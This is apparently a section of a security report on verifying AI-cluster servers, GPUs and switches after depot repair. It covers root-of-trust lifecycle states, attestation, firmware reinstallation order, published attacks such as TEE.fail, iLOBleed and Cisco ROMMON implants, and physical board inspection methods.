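Guessing the token is hopeless. Even with all 24 attempts, the chance of success is 24 ÷ 2¹²⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻³⁸.

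The chip also derives its keys partly from its lifecycle state, so in the RMA state its keys change and it can no longer sign as the device it was before. OpenTitan's designers did this partly to keep the chipmaker from impersonating a customer after opening the customer's chip. A chip that has entered RMA can never return to production. It can only move to SCRAP, a state in which it is permanently disabled.

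Software on the chip can read the counter, so it could be useful to an operator. If the baseline includes the count, a higher count on return means someone requested a state change while the chip was away, even if the request failed.

OpenTitan has a second production state, PROD_END, which works like PROD except that the chip can never enter RMA. A buyer that chooses PROD_END loses some ability to analyze failures but knows that no workshop can unlock the chip through RMA.

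### The signed debug unlock in Caliptra

Caliptra uses OpenTitan's lifecycle controller and has the same RMA state. A request to enter that state needs a signal on a physical pin as well as the token, so nobody can make it over the network. Once the chip is in the RMA state, Caliptra clears its real secrets and can't use its old identity.

Caliptra also has a less drastic option, a debug unlock for chips that stay in production. The CHIPS Alliance hardware specification describes the unlock sequence.

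1. Someone sets a pin on the chip before it starts, to signal that they want debugging access.
2. The chip erases its working copies of the secrets from which it derives its identity.
3. The engineer requests one of up to eight levels of access, and the chip replies with its identifier and a random challenge.
4. The engineer returns the challenge with two signatures, one of them of a type designed to resist quantum computers.
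5. The chip checks that the signing keys match a fingerprint that the manufacturer stored in its fuses, verifies the signatures and opens the requested level.

Attestation can reveal a debug unlock while the chip is still unlocked. A well-known debug value replaces the chip's secret, which changes its keys, and the certificate for its first firmware carries a debug flag. But the unlock doesn't change the fused lifecycle state. After a power cycle, the chip locks itself, reloads its real secrets and gets its old identity back, so its attestation looks the same as one from a chip that was never unlocked.

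The hardware specification describes the secrets as "irreversibly destroyed" in one place and "temporarily zeroized" in another. The second description must be the right one for the secrets as a whole, because Caliptra's core specification allows an unlocked chip to return to its locked production state after a full restart. The chip couldn't keep its old identity if the fuses had been wiped. It destroys only the copy of the secrets it was using at the time.

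A past debug unlock doesn't expose the chip's working secrets, because the chip erases them before it opens. Someone with debugging access could still alter stored firmware, but the next attestation measures that firmware. Caliptra's certificate also covers several fuse settings, including the fingerprints of the vendor's and owner's keys and whether protection against old firmware is off. The design doesn't give the operator a record of past unlocks, so a repair contract should require the depot to report each one.

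OpenTitan's designers considered a similar unlock for production chips but rejected it as too dangerous, because an outsider could take control of the chip without its processor detecting anything.

| | OpenTitan, RMA state | Caliptra, RMA state | Caliptra, signed debug unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone needs | The chip's own token | A token and a signal on a pin | Signing keys that the chip recognizes and a signal on a pin |
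| Effect on secrets | Erases the owner's flash and changes the derived keys | Clears the real secrets | Clears the working copies until a full restart |
| Can the chip return to production? | No | No | Yes |
| Does a later report reveal it? | Yes, the old identity is gone | Yes, the old identity is gone | Only while the chip is unlocked |

A returned chip in the "Production End" (ProdEnd) state is fit for service, and the signed unlock still works on it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists ProdEnd as one of the two states in which a chip can leave the factory, and the hardware specification defines it as identical to Prod except that the chip can never enter RMA. However, one sentence in the guide reads as though a chip in ProdEnd, like one in RMA, were at the end of its working life. That is true only of RMA, so the sentence could lead an operator to reject good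 hardware.

A Caliptra chip can move from the Prod lifecycle state to ProdEnd but not back, so a chip that shows Prod where the baseline lists ProdEnd must be a different chip. Caliptra's certificates mark both states as production, so staff would have to read the lifecycle controller to tell them apart.

### Testing a board that returns under its old serial number

Under these rules, if the depot kept the original chip and returned it to service, the chip should show its old identity and a production state with debugging closed. If the depot had to put the chip into an irreversible RMA state, it must have fitted a different one, and the repair report should include the new chip's identity. A device that comes back with its old serial number but an unexplained new chip identity needs investigation.

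| What the signed report shows | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Old identity, production state, debugging closed | The original chip is back | Continue to the firmware and physical checks |
| New identity that matches what the vendor sent in advance | A documented replacement | Treat it as a new part and start a new baseline |
| New identity that nobody has documented | An undocumented repair, a mix-up or a substitution | Keep it in quarantine and ask the depot |
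| Debugging open | Someone left the chip unlocked, or it is in an RMA state | Restart it once; if debugging is still open, return it |
| No report from a part that used to sign | A fault, an incompatible part or a substitution | Keep it in quarantine |

For example, a depot might return a GPU module with a note saying that its engineers opened the GPU for failure analysis and found nothing wrong. That note could be true if the root of trust follows Caliptra's rules, but not if it follows OpenTitan's, because the GPU couldn't then have come back with its old identity. The operator can't interpret the result without knowing which rules apply to the product.

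A board may carry several roots of trust, each with its own state. Staff should apply the test to each one, because a workshop that replaced the BMC would have had no reason to touch the GPUs.

### What NVIDIA, AMD and Intel disclose

NVIDIA reports a GPU's debug state only as "enabled" or "disabled". The one-line definition doesn't cover whether the GPU keeps a record of an earlier unlock, who can authorize an unlock, or whether a GPU can return to service after failure analysis. The Open Compute Project requires a debug field and a nonce in every report in its newer format, so more vendors should report at least whether debug is enabled.

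SPDM has a field where a device can report its mode, but only devices that support the feature have to fill it in. As of December 2025, the network devices that NVIDIA (2025) documented used version 1.1 of the protocol, although DMTF had published version 1.4 that May. Operators therefore can't assume that an older device has the field.

AMD's and Intel's attestation reports also have a debug flag, but it shows only whether the host server may inspect the protected virtual machine's memory. It does not cover a repair depot's access to the processor's circuits, so a "debug off" result from a CPU can mislead someone looking for signs of a depot's work.

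Before signing a support contract, an operator should ask all three companies how a chip's identity and report change when their engineers open it for analysis, and whether that chip could be returned to a customer. If a company won't answer, an unchanged identity is still evidence that the chip is the original one, but the debug flag shows only the chip's debug state when the report was made.

### What a passing report leaves out

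Passive added components and devices on a connection don't appear in any report, so finding them is a job for physical inspection.

Even within a chip, the signed report covers only what the chip's maker chooses to measure. DMTF leaves nearly all of that choice to the maker, so two devices that support SPDM may report very different amounts. The operator should get a description of each measurement and look for firmware that no measurement covers.

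A root of trust is much harder to bypass when it is inside the chip it protects. On some boards it is a separate chip that checks the firmware of a larger one, and CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker with physical access and reasonable skill can bypass this arrangement. People in a repair workshop have both the access and the skill. Caliptra is a root of trust built into the chip it protects, but its threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's packaging.

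The whole process also depends on the vendor. NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and answers revocation queries. Using another company's service may not remove this dependence. When Intel checks a server with an NVIDIA GPU, it verifies its own CPU's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, the customer gets no result at all.

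For most operators this is acceptable, since they already rely on NVIDIA to design the chip. But if the vendor also runs the depot, the same company repairs the part and supplies the reference values used to check it. If an insider could get altered firmware signed and added to those values, the firmware would pass every check in this section. An operator's own baseline helps a little, because it would show that the firmware had changed, even to a version that NVIDIA approves.

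### TEE.fail and the memory-bus attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed that an attacker with physical access can steal the keys on which attestation depends. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

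Researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two features that protect a virtual machine's data even from the company running the server. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports, taken from fully updated machines that the normal checks rated as trusted. With stolen keys, the researchers could also run AI workloads without NVIDIA's confidential computing protection and still pass its attestation. Two attacks on older DDR4 memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared only weeks before.

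AMD and Intel don't plan to fix it. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the result and states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel doesn't intend to issue a mitigation either, according to SC Media. This position is defensible for a feature aimed at software attacks, but it isn't much help to a company that has just sent a server to a workshop.

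TEE.fail matters most for whole servers and compute trays, which contain CPUs and their memory, while a loose GPU module has neither. The attacker also needs the machine to be running, which is normal during a repair that takes weeks. Afterward, the attacker could remove the attack device and return the server with nothing for an inspector to find.

An impostor that signs reports with a CPU key exposed by TEE.fail is a serious problem for a customer who rents a server and can check it only remotely. It is less useful against an operator with its own server in its own rack, because the attacker would still have to get the impostor into the building. The impostor would also have to pass the checks on the TPM, the BMC and each GPU, which have their own keys, so those reports are still useful if the CPU's key is stolen.

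### What revocation and fresh keys can repair

If a vendor learns that someone has stolen a chip's key, it can revoke the chip's certificate. NVIDIA's results show the certificate's revocation status as good, revoked or unknown, and give the reason for any revocation. A certificate that is only on hold produces a warning. Staff should not accept a part with an "unknown" status until they get a clear answer, since an attacker who controlled the network could block the query.

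Revoking a stolen key works only after someone has noticed the theft. It also leaves the real chip distrusted along with the copy, so the operator may have to replace a chip that still works. Nor does revocation fix the weakness that exposed the key. If a vendor issued new keys to every server affected by TEE.fail, an attacker with the same equipment could steal those too.

Fresh keys are more useful once the exposure has ended, as it has when a part is back from the depot. In Caliptra, a chip's factory identity comes from a secret that never changes, but the owner can add random data in two one-time slots. The chip then derives an additional owner identity from the factory secret and the contents of both slots. Someone who stole the factory secret before the owner filled a slot can't calculate the new identity.

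CHIPS Alliance designed this mainly for new parts, and notes that it doesn't protect a chip whose contents an attacker copies during a later RMA. By then both slots may be full, and the attacker could copy them too. An operator could instead fill one slot when the chip is new and the other when it first returns from repair, which would give the chip an identity that nobody at the depot could have copied. This works for only one repair because there are only two slots.

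The factory key signs the certificate for the new identity, so an attacker who has stolen that key could certify a false identity. Staff should therefore register the chip over a direct connection in the quarantine area, where nobody can intercept the exchange. From then on, the verifier should accept only that identity from the chip, even if another one arrives with a valid factory signature.

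## Reinstalling firmware from a trusted source

Many parts can't sign an attestation report, so the usual evidence of what firmware they run is a version number, which altered firmware can fake. An operator should therefore reinstall the firmware on a returned machine even when every version matches the baseline.

Reinstalling also destroys evidence, so staff should save the attestation reports first. If a report shows firmware that the vendor doesn't recognize, staff should leave the machine unchanged and hand it to investigators.

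The firmware files should come from the vendor, never from the depot or the machine's own drives. For the DGX B200, customers have to download firmware manually from a support portal, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*. Staff can download the files on a trusted computer, check each one's signature and hash, and carry them into quarantine. A large operator should keep a library of approved files so that every returned server gets the same ones.

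### iLOBleed, the malware that faked updates

In December 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported malware, which it named iLOBleed, in iLO, the BMC in HPE's servers. The firm had been investigating attacks on Iranian organizations since 2020. The attackers used iLOBleed to wipe servers' disks and set it to repeat the wipe at intervals, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. A server that staff had rebuilt could therefore lose its data again.

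When an administrator tried to update an infected iLO, the malware blocked the update, faked its progress and then displayed the new version number. An administrator could still spot the malware because it showed the old iLO screens, which HPE had redesigned. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* warns that the attackers would probably fix this mismatch once it was public.

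HPE (2022) replied that the underlying flaw affected only iLO 4, that it had patched the flaw in 2017, and that customers should install the update. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's user forum, a member of Amnpardaz objected that an update can't help a server that is already infected, because the malware only fakes the installation. An attacker could also downgrade a clean server to an older version that still had the flaw, infect it, and then update it again. The member also warned that owners had no way to verify iLO firmware directly. Amnpardaz released a free scanner for this later that month.

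IBM's cleaning process in the Cloudborne experiment left changed BMC firmware in place. The iLOBleed malware survived even when administrators tried to replace the firmware. Nobody has established how iLOBleed first got onto the servers, and nothing links it to repairs.

### Three ways to replace firmware

The three methods differ mainly in whether the old firmware can interfere with the reinstallation. The times for recovery and direct programming are rough estimates.

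| | Update run by the existing firmware | Recovery by a separate root of trust | Direct programming and read-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff must trust | The firmware they want to replace | The root of trust, its keys and the recovery image | The programming device, the computer that runs it and the image file |
| Time | One to two hours for a whole server, mostly unattended | Minutes per part, then a normal update | Several hours of skilled work, including disassembly |
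| Effect on warranty | None | None if staff follow the vendor's procedure | May void it, unless the vendor agrees or does the work |
| Parts it reaches | Nearly all parts for which the vendor publishes firmware | Parts designed for it, such as some BMCs, GPUs and network cards | Parts with firmware in a separate memory chip, mainly the BMC and motherboard |

An ordinary update takes the least effort. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* gives about 85 minutes for the CPU tray if staff update its components in sequence, or 63 minutes in parallel, and 10.5 minutes for the GPU tray. At IBM's crash rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need firmware reinstalled on about eight servers a day. Updating both trays in each server, even in sequence, would take under 13 hours of machine time a day in total, little of which needs staff attention. Staff can't update one GPU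 by itself on a DGX B200, so checking a single returned module means updating the whole GPU tray in the test server.

Recovery is designed for firmware that is too damaged to update itself. Under the Open Compute Project model, each device's root of trust checks the firmware at startup, protects it during updates and restores it after corruption. *Firmware Recovery Protocols* (Joseph, 2025) describes a two-stage recovery for devices such as GPUs, CPUs and network cards. The device first receives a small piece of starting firmware over a management connection, and that firmware makes it possible to install the rest. CHIPS Alliance added update and recovery functions to Caliptra, its root of trust inside the chip, in version 2.

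This method also depends on the BMC. In Antmicro's *Recovery flow*, which follows the Open Compute Project standard, a device such as the BMC sends the recovery image to the part. A sound root of trust would reject an unsigned image, but an altered BMC could still withhold the image or send an old one.

Altered firmware that runs normally doesn't look damaged, so automatic recovery may never start. Lenovo's *BMC Recovery* describes automatic recovery when the main image is corrupted or fails to start, and a "Force Recovery" option that starts the process at the next reboot. Before relying on this option, an operator should check whether the existing BMC firmware handles the request. If it does, altered firmware could ignore the request, and staff would need a physical switch or a connection that bypasses the BMC.

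Recovery images can also become outdated. Some chips store the image in memory that can't be rewritten, so an attacker can't alter it. But if the manufacturer later revokes the key that signed the image, the chip may refuse to start it, according to Microchip's *Factory Reset (Immutable Recovery Image)*. A replaceable image avoids this problem, but an attacker could change it. With either kind, staff should install the current firmware immediately after a recovery.

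Direct programming replaces the old firmware without running it. With the power disconnected, a technician attaches a programmer to the memory chip, saves the old contents, writes the new image, then reads the chip back to check that it matches the image. This would have removed iLOBleed. Investigators can also use the saved copy to find out whether anyone had changed the old firmware.

Comparing the chip's contents with the firmware file is difficult because the chip usually also holds settings, serial numbers and network addresses that differ between units. Staff need the vendor's map of which areas should match the file. They also have to restore the unit's own data without copying back a setting that an attacker left there. Any second copy of the firmware on the board needs the same treatment.

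For most returned machines, an ordinary firmware update plus attestation is a reasonable compromise. Direct programming makes more sense for a server's BMC when the operator expects to be targeted by foreign states and the server spent weeks at a depot, identified as that operator's. On an NVIDIA system, direct programming needs the same permission as photographing the inner boards.

### Supermicro's image checks

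Before a BMC accepts new firmware, it should check the vendor's signature on the image. Binarly, a firmware security company, spent more than a year finding ways around this check on Supermicro boards. Supermicro patched the first flaw in January 2025. Binarly then bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, both of which Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, described that September. It bypassed those fixes as well, and Supermicro released another set in January 2026, according to Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*

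Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalog of security flaws. The table gives the firmware versions for the two motherboards that Binarly used as examples.

| Flaw | Published | Board | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12STW-F | 01.06.17, which Binarly bypassed |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12STW-F | 01.07.09, which Binarly bypassed |
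| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13SEM-F | 01.05.02, which Binarly bypassed |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12STW-F | 01.08.08 |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13SEM-F | 01.06.10 |

In each case, someone with administrator access to the BMC could install altered firmware that passed the signature check and stayed in place after a restart. On the X13SEM-F, the altered code ran whether or not the board's root-of-trust feature was on. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the public record for one of the September flaws, lists no known exploitation. Many other Supermicro products use the same kinds of check, so operators should check the company's bulletins for their own boards.

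Ivanov concludes that the January 2026 versions fix the flaws but raises two concerns. Supermicro still signs with the same keys, and on the X13SEM-F the new check runs inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where someone who already controls the BMC could bypass it. A depot technician may well have had that control. If a board comes back with firmware older than these fixes, its BMC's acceptance of the image is no evidence that the image is genuine. Reading the memory chip and comparing its contents with Supermicro's file would provide much better evidence.

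### Blocking old signed versions

A signature proves who made a piece of firmware, but an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. If a device accepts that version, an attacker can reinstall it and exploit the flaw. *Rollback protection* prevents this by storing in fuses or protected memory the lowest version the device may run, and rejecting anything older.

Many systems lack rollback protection or leave it off. HPE's iLO 5 had a setting to block downgrades in January 2022, but customers had to turn it on, and Amnpardaz knew of no equivalent on older servers. NIST's older guidelines for startup firmware, SP 800-147, recommend rollback protection but don't require it, according to one of their authors in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*. NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL Update Examples* shows that the GB200's switch tray accepts downgrades by default, and that staff can downgrade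 the BMC and compute tray by setting a "ForceUpdate" flag.

Vendors have a practical reason to allow downgrades, because new firmware sometimes causes faults and operators want to go back. Rollback protection in fuses prevents this. A replacement part may also arrive with a minimum firmware version higher than the version the operator has approved for the rest of its cluster. NVIDIA has documented a smaller example on the DGX B200. Once staff install firmware bundle 26.07.1, going back to an earlier bundle fails for the retimers (chips that clean up signals on fast connections), even though both bundles have the same retimer firmware version number.

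A sensible policy is to run a new version on a few machines for some weeks, install it everywhere, and only then raise the minimum allowed version. Staff should also try to install an older signed version on a test machine of each type and confirm that the installation fails. If only the BMC's update program checks the version, someone in a workshop can still write old firmware directly to the memory chip. A root of trust that checks the minimum at every startup would stop that too.

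### The order of work on a GPU server

The BMC comes first because it delivers firmware to most of the other parts. If it is still running altered code, it could discard their updates and report success, as iLOBleed did with updates to the BMC's own firmware. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for an eight-GPU DGX server, with additions for a machine that someone may have altered.

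1. BMC. Staff install the new firmware and restart the BMC, so that the new code handles everything that follows.
2. System firmware and the rest of the motherboard tray. One package covers the startup firmware, the external root-of-trust chips, PCIe switches, retimers, power supplies and programmable logic (chips whose circuits come from a file that staff can replace).
3. GPU modules. A second package covers the GPUs, the NVLink switch chips and the GPU tray's own controllers. If the GPU firmware is very old, staff have to install an intermediate version first.
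4. Second copies. The BMC and the system firmware each have a spare copy in memory, and staff overwrite both spares with the new version.
5. Full power removal. Staff unplug every power supply for five to six minutes.
6. Network cards. A program on the server's operating system updates these, so the server should start from a clean system that the operator supplies. A BlueField-3 card also needs a fresh copy of its own operating system.
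7. Storage and the TPM. The BMC delivers these updates too, and it needs a recent version to support them.

Update tools are designed to change the firmware version, so they may not reinstall a version that is already there. The motherboard package skips the BMC in that case unless staff force the update. Copying the main firmware to the spare fails if both have the same version number, so an altered spare with the right number would stay in place. Staff can avoid this by installing a different approved version in the main copy and then copying it to the spare.

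Some parts are easy to miss. NVIDIA tells customers to expect an error for one ConnectX-7 device when its tool updates the network cards in this server. The device is an internal bridge with a separate update process, and staff who learn to ignore the error may never update it. On the GB300 compute tray, Lenovo requires a separate update for each of the four ConnectX-8 ports. A rack of 18 trays therefore needs 72 updates, so a script should run them and count the results.

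New firmware runs only after the right kind of restart. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, the BMC needs only its own reset, the startup firmware and GPU tray need a cold reset of the server, and the external root-of-trust chips and some programmable logic need all power removed. Staff should therefore unplug the machine and restart it before taking new signed measurements.

Even when staff reinstall firmware in the right order, the rest of the server may still be running old code while the BMC receives its new firmware, and altered system firmware might be able to change the BMC again. For a machine under suspicion, staff should reinstall the BMC firmware a second time at the end. This adds minutes to a job that already takes more than an hour.

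NVIDIA's *Overview* gives a similar order for the rack-scale GB200 and GB300, with the BMC package first, the package for the rest of the compute tray second, and a power cycle after each.

### The order of work on a switch

An NVLink switch tray has a BMC, an operating system called NVOS, and a control computer with its own startup firmware. NVIDIA's *Upgrading System Firmware* gives the following upgrade order and times.

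| Order | Component | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BMC | 12 minutes |
| 2 | FPGA, a large programmable logic chip | 2 minutes |
| 3 | External root of trust | 15 seconds |
| 4 | CPLDs, smaller programmable logic chips | 10 minutes |
| 5 | Startup firmware of the control computer, with its root of trust | About 4 minutes |
| 6 | NVOS | 10 minutes |

That comes to about 39 minutes, plus restarts. NVOS includes the firmware for the chips that forward traffic and installs it automatically, but an administrator can set NVOS to use a different file. If that setting survives the reinstallation, the switch may keep using the other file, so staff should confirm that the firmware source is "default". Optical transceivers need separate updates through NVOS.

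A switch from another maker may have no BMC. Staff then have to reinstall the boot code first, preferably from outside the switch, because it loads everything else. Next they can start the control computer from a fresh image, install the operating system, and use it to update the programmable logic and the forwarding chip. If they had to install the boot code from the old operating system, they can reinstall it at the end. If the vendor specifies another order, they should follow it, because an interrupted or incompatible update can leave a switch unable to start.

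### Boot code in Cisco firewalls

Updating a device's operating system can leave altered boot code in place, as it did in attacks on Cisco's ASA 5500-X firewalls. Government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate the attacks in May 2025, and Cisco (2025) published its findings on September 25. The attackers had broken in over the internet through unpatched flaws. On some devices, they had also changed ROMMON, the code that starts the firewall and loads its operating system, and the change survived restarts and software upgrades.

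Cisco found altered ROMMON only on models without *Secure Boot*, a feature that makes each stage of startup check the signature on the next. The compromised models were the 5512-X, 5515-X, 5525-X, 5545-X, 5555-X and 5585-X. Cisco saw no successful attacks on the 5506-X, 5508-X and 5516-X, which have Secure Boot. Cisco's support for all the malware's targets had ended or would end by September 30, 2025, according to *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

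The fixed software checks ROMMON when it starts, removes the change the attackers made, writes a log file and restarts the firewall. Cisco lists five models for this cleanup, which don't include the 5585-X. Cisco also told customers who suspected a compromise to reset the device and replace all passwords, certificates and keys. The cleanup targets one known change rather than rewriting the boot code regardless of its contents.

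Secure Boot protected less than those findings suggested. In April 2026, Cisco disclosed that the same group had another implant, which survived upgrades to the September releases. It was in the base operating system of the Firepower 1000, 2100, 4100 and 9300 series and the Secure Firewall 1200, 3100 and 4200 series, all of which support Secure Boot. The attackers had broken in before customers installed the fixes. CyberScoop reported that the US agency CISA had found the implant on a federal agency's Firepower device after noticing suspicious connections. Secure Boot can also have flaws itself. Cisco (2022) fixed one in the Secure Firewall 3100 that let an attacker run persistent code at startup.

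For the 2026 implant, Cisco recommends erasing the device and installing a fixed release from scratch, because an upgrade keeps too much of the old system. Unplugging the device also removes the implant, but the ordinary restart and shutdown commands do not. Cisco lists unplugging it as a possible temporary measure but advises against it because it can corrupt the disk.

These were remote attacks on firewalls, but a returned switch has similar layers, and an AI operator may still be using old switch models. The operator should reinstall every layer instead of upgrading only the top one, and disconnect the power before trusting the result. Switches without Secure Boot are poor candidates for depot repair. An operator that sends one anyway should have the boot code rewritten directly when the switch returns, or replace the switch.

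### What stays after reinstallation

NIST notes that makers often install firmware that nobody can change afterward. This is true of the first code in many roots of trust, so neither a workshop nor the operator can alter it. Someone could still replace the whole chip with one containing different code, and no update would correct that.

Other chips accept new code only through the maker's factory tools. These may include small controllers in fans, voltage regulators, cheap power supplies and some optical modules. The operator has no firmware file to install and cannot read the existing code, but a repair workshop may have the tools. If such a part is a concern, replacing it is usually cheaper than investigating it, as long as the new one comes from a different source.

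Reinstalling firmware does not remove hardware that was added to the board, and that hardware may be able to change the firmware again. A series of clean measurements is therefore stronger evidence than a single one taken just after reinstallation. Staff could repeat the measurements after the machine has run in quarantine for a few days and compare the results. If the firmware has changed and nobody updated it, something in the machine or on its network changed it, and reinstalling it again would only hide the problem for a while.

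## Physical inspection of repaired and refurbished boards

Reinstalling firmware doesn't remove added hardware, so someone has to examine the board itself to find an extra component. Repair makes this harder because an inspector who compares the board with its baseline will notice changes from the repair that could also be signs of tampering. A workshop that fixes a motherboard or GPU module leaves fresh solder, fits parts from other makers or later batches, and may replace the whole board with a newer revision.

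*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with chips. Legitimate reprogramming at a depot can hide an unauthorized change, and the electrical measurements of aged genuine parts overlap with those of counterfeit or reworked parts. A difference is therefore a reason to ask the depot for an explanation, and a serious warning if the depot doesn't have one.

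### Comparing a board with itself or with another board

When the same unit comes back, staff can compare it with earlier images of that unit. Ordinary variation between boards then doesn't matter, and anything outside the repaired area should look as it did before. Staff would miss an alteration made before the earlier images were taken, though, because it would appear in both sets.

For an exchanged unit, staff need a reference sample of one or more trusted boards of the same model and revision. Even untampered boards of the same model can differ. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) bought seven new MSI computer motherboards of one model for *PDNPulse* and found that they came from two production lines, which used different versions of a power transistor. They also bought 13 copies of a small hobbyist board from one vendor and found that these came from two batches that looked identical but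 had different electrical properties.

A reference set should therefore include several boards from every batch in use. An operator with thousands of identical servers can assemble one from its own stock, but a small operator may have to ask the vendor for one. If all the reference boards came from the same compromised source, an altered board would match them.

*Parasitic Circus* (2024) proposes calculating a board's expected electrical signature from its design files, which would remove the need for a physical sample. Few operators will see the design files for an NVIDIA board, but NVIDIA could run the calculation itself and give customers only the result.

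### What each method measures

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), meant for AI systems that the most capable states might attack, recommends physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward. It lists radiographic examination, material analysis and electrical testing as suitable techniques. The table compares these with simpler methods. The times for weighing and electrical tests are rough estimates, and none includes taking the machine apart.

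| Method | What it measures | What it can miss | Time per board | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual comparison | Visible parts, markings, solder and wires | Anything under a chip or inside the board, and good look-alikes | Seconds with a camera, minutes with a microscope | Heat sinks, cold plates, dirt |
| Weighing | Total mass | Small chips, and swaps of similar weight | Minutes | New solder, thermal paste, leftover coolant |
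| X-ray imaging | Internal connections, solder joints, hidden parts | Changed code, and different chips in similar packages | Hours for a 3D image | Thick metal, overlapping layers |
| Power network measurement | How the board's power supply circuits respond to signals of different frequencies | Changes inside a chip's circuits, and implants not connected to the circuits measured | About an hour | Large numbers of capacitors, and contact points hidden under heat sinks |
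| Signal line measurement | Electrical properties of individual connections | Anything not attached to the lines tested | Minutes, after long preparation for each board type | Dense boards with few places to attach a probe |

Heat sinks and cold plates (metal blocks through which coolant flows) are the main practical obstacle to inspecting AI hardware, because they cover the GPU and many of the parts around it. A technician who removes one has to replace the thermal material underneath and, with liquid cooling, may have to drain a coolant line. A depot often has to remove the heat sink anyway, so it can more easily take the photographs.

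### Photographs and weight

*The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a review of inspection methods, reports that a camera for board inspection costs between $100 and $5,000. Microscopes show much smaller features, but covering a large board means stitching many images together, which can leave false marks at the joins.

Software can compare a board with reference boards. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning* (Weiss, 2025) describes a system from the inspection company Cybord that learns the normal variation in a board's layout from 20 to 100 of them, then marks anything missing, added or swapped. On boards from production lines, it found a hand-added wire, a chip soldered on top of another chip, and an unapproved maker's oscillator that was electrically equivalent to the correct one.

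Weiss reports that the system raised false alarms less than 0.5 percent of the time, missed under 1 percent of anomalies and needed less than a second of processing per board. These are the best published figures for visual inspection here, but they come from a vendor, and Weiss doesn't say how many altered boards they are based on or give a separate rate for repaired ones. The software was less accurate at finding and classifying components on used boards. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.96 on pristine boards, 0.92 on cleaned scrap boards and 0.82 on dirty ones. Staff should therefore clean a returned board before photographing it. A person still has to decide whether a difference is due to fraud, error or rework.

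Weighing is quick but unlikely to reveal very small implants, and there seems to be no published experiment on using it to find implants of any size. Linux Pro Magazine's *An introduction to electronic weighing* gives the example of a 10-kilogram scale that divides its range into 10,000 steps of one gram each, and in practice the scale is less precise than that. A very small chip weighs around a hundredth of a gram, and the new solder and thermal paste from a repair can easily weigh more. An eight-GPU server weighs over 100 kilograms, so a scale with the same number of steps would have steps of more than 10 grams. Weighing could still expose a crude substitution, such as a power supply with parts missing.

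### X-ray imaging

In the best-known success of X-ray inspection, US investigators found Soviet bugs in typewriters at a US embassy in the 1980s. The bugs were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine, and only X-ray equipment could reveal them, according to LinuxSecurity's *How Soviets used IBM Selectric keyloggers to spy on US diplomats*. NSA analysts had already examined an implant from another country's embassy, but it was very different from the ones in the typewriters, according to an NSA history published by the Department of Defense. An inspector who looked only for copies of that earlier implant could have missed the ones in the typewriters.

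Comparing a board with a known good one avoids this problem, because the inspector doesn't need to know what an implant looks like. A declassified NSA article describes inspectors studying X-ray film on a light table, sometimes next to an X-ray of a device known to be good. The agency wanted a system that could determine for certain whether someone had tampered with a device. In the meantime, it used computers to manage the image archive and help people compare images.

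Circuit boards have become harder to X-ray since then. An ordinary X-ray flattens the whole board into one picture, so copper layers and components on both sides overlap. Computed tomography (CT) builds a 3D image from many angles, but a wide, flat board absorbs too much radiation when viewed edge-on. *Laminography* avoids this by viewing the board at a tilt, but its depth resolution is poorer. *LaminoDiff* (2026) explains that neighboring layers can blur together in the image, which makes it hard to tell which layer a connection is on or whether a *via*, a vertical connection between layers, is unbroken.

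Better software can sharpen X-ray images of boards. On one test board in *PSF-Informed Reconstruction* (2026), two standard ways of computing the image left overlapping shadows and blurred edges that partly hid faulty solder joints and air bubbles. A new filter made these details sharper, and an inspector would also want to see them around a replaced chip. But a sharper image doesn't establish how many defects an inspector would find, and Mehta and colleagues point out that an inspector still can't identify a component from X-rays alone.

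If each board took four hours, X-raying all 9,000 returns a year would take 36,000 hours, or about four machines running day and night. Thummala and colleagues estimate that the most thorough laboratory methods, which include CT and taking chips apart, take days to weeks per device. Most operators will therefore want to reserve X-rays for boards that have already failed a quicker check.

### Electrical measurement

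Factories already use electrical tests to find assembly faults. In an in-circuit test, probes touch many points on the board and check values such as resistance and capacitance. Mehta and colleagues note that this test is difficult on densely populated, multi-layer boards and finds an implant only if the implant affects a point the probes touch. Other tests send a pulse down a signal line and check for changes in its reflection, which could reveal a device attached to that line but not one attached elsewhere.

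The *power delivery network*, the circuits that carry power to every chip, covers much more of the board. Most implants need power, so they usually have to connect to this network. Zhu and colleagues measure the network with the board switched off.

1. They choose a *voltage domain*, a group of parts that share one supply voltage, and several points where a probe can touch it.
2. An instrument called a vector network analyzer sends in signals from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz and measures the impedance, or opposition to current, at 1,024 frequencies. They repeat this at each point and between each pair of points. With *n* points, this gives *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 curves, so six points give 21.
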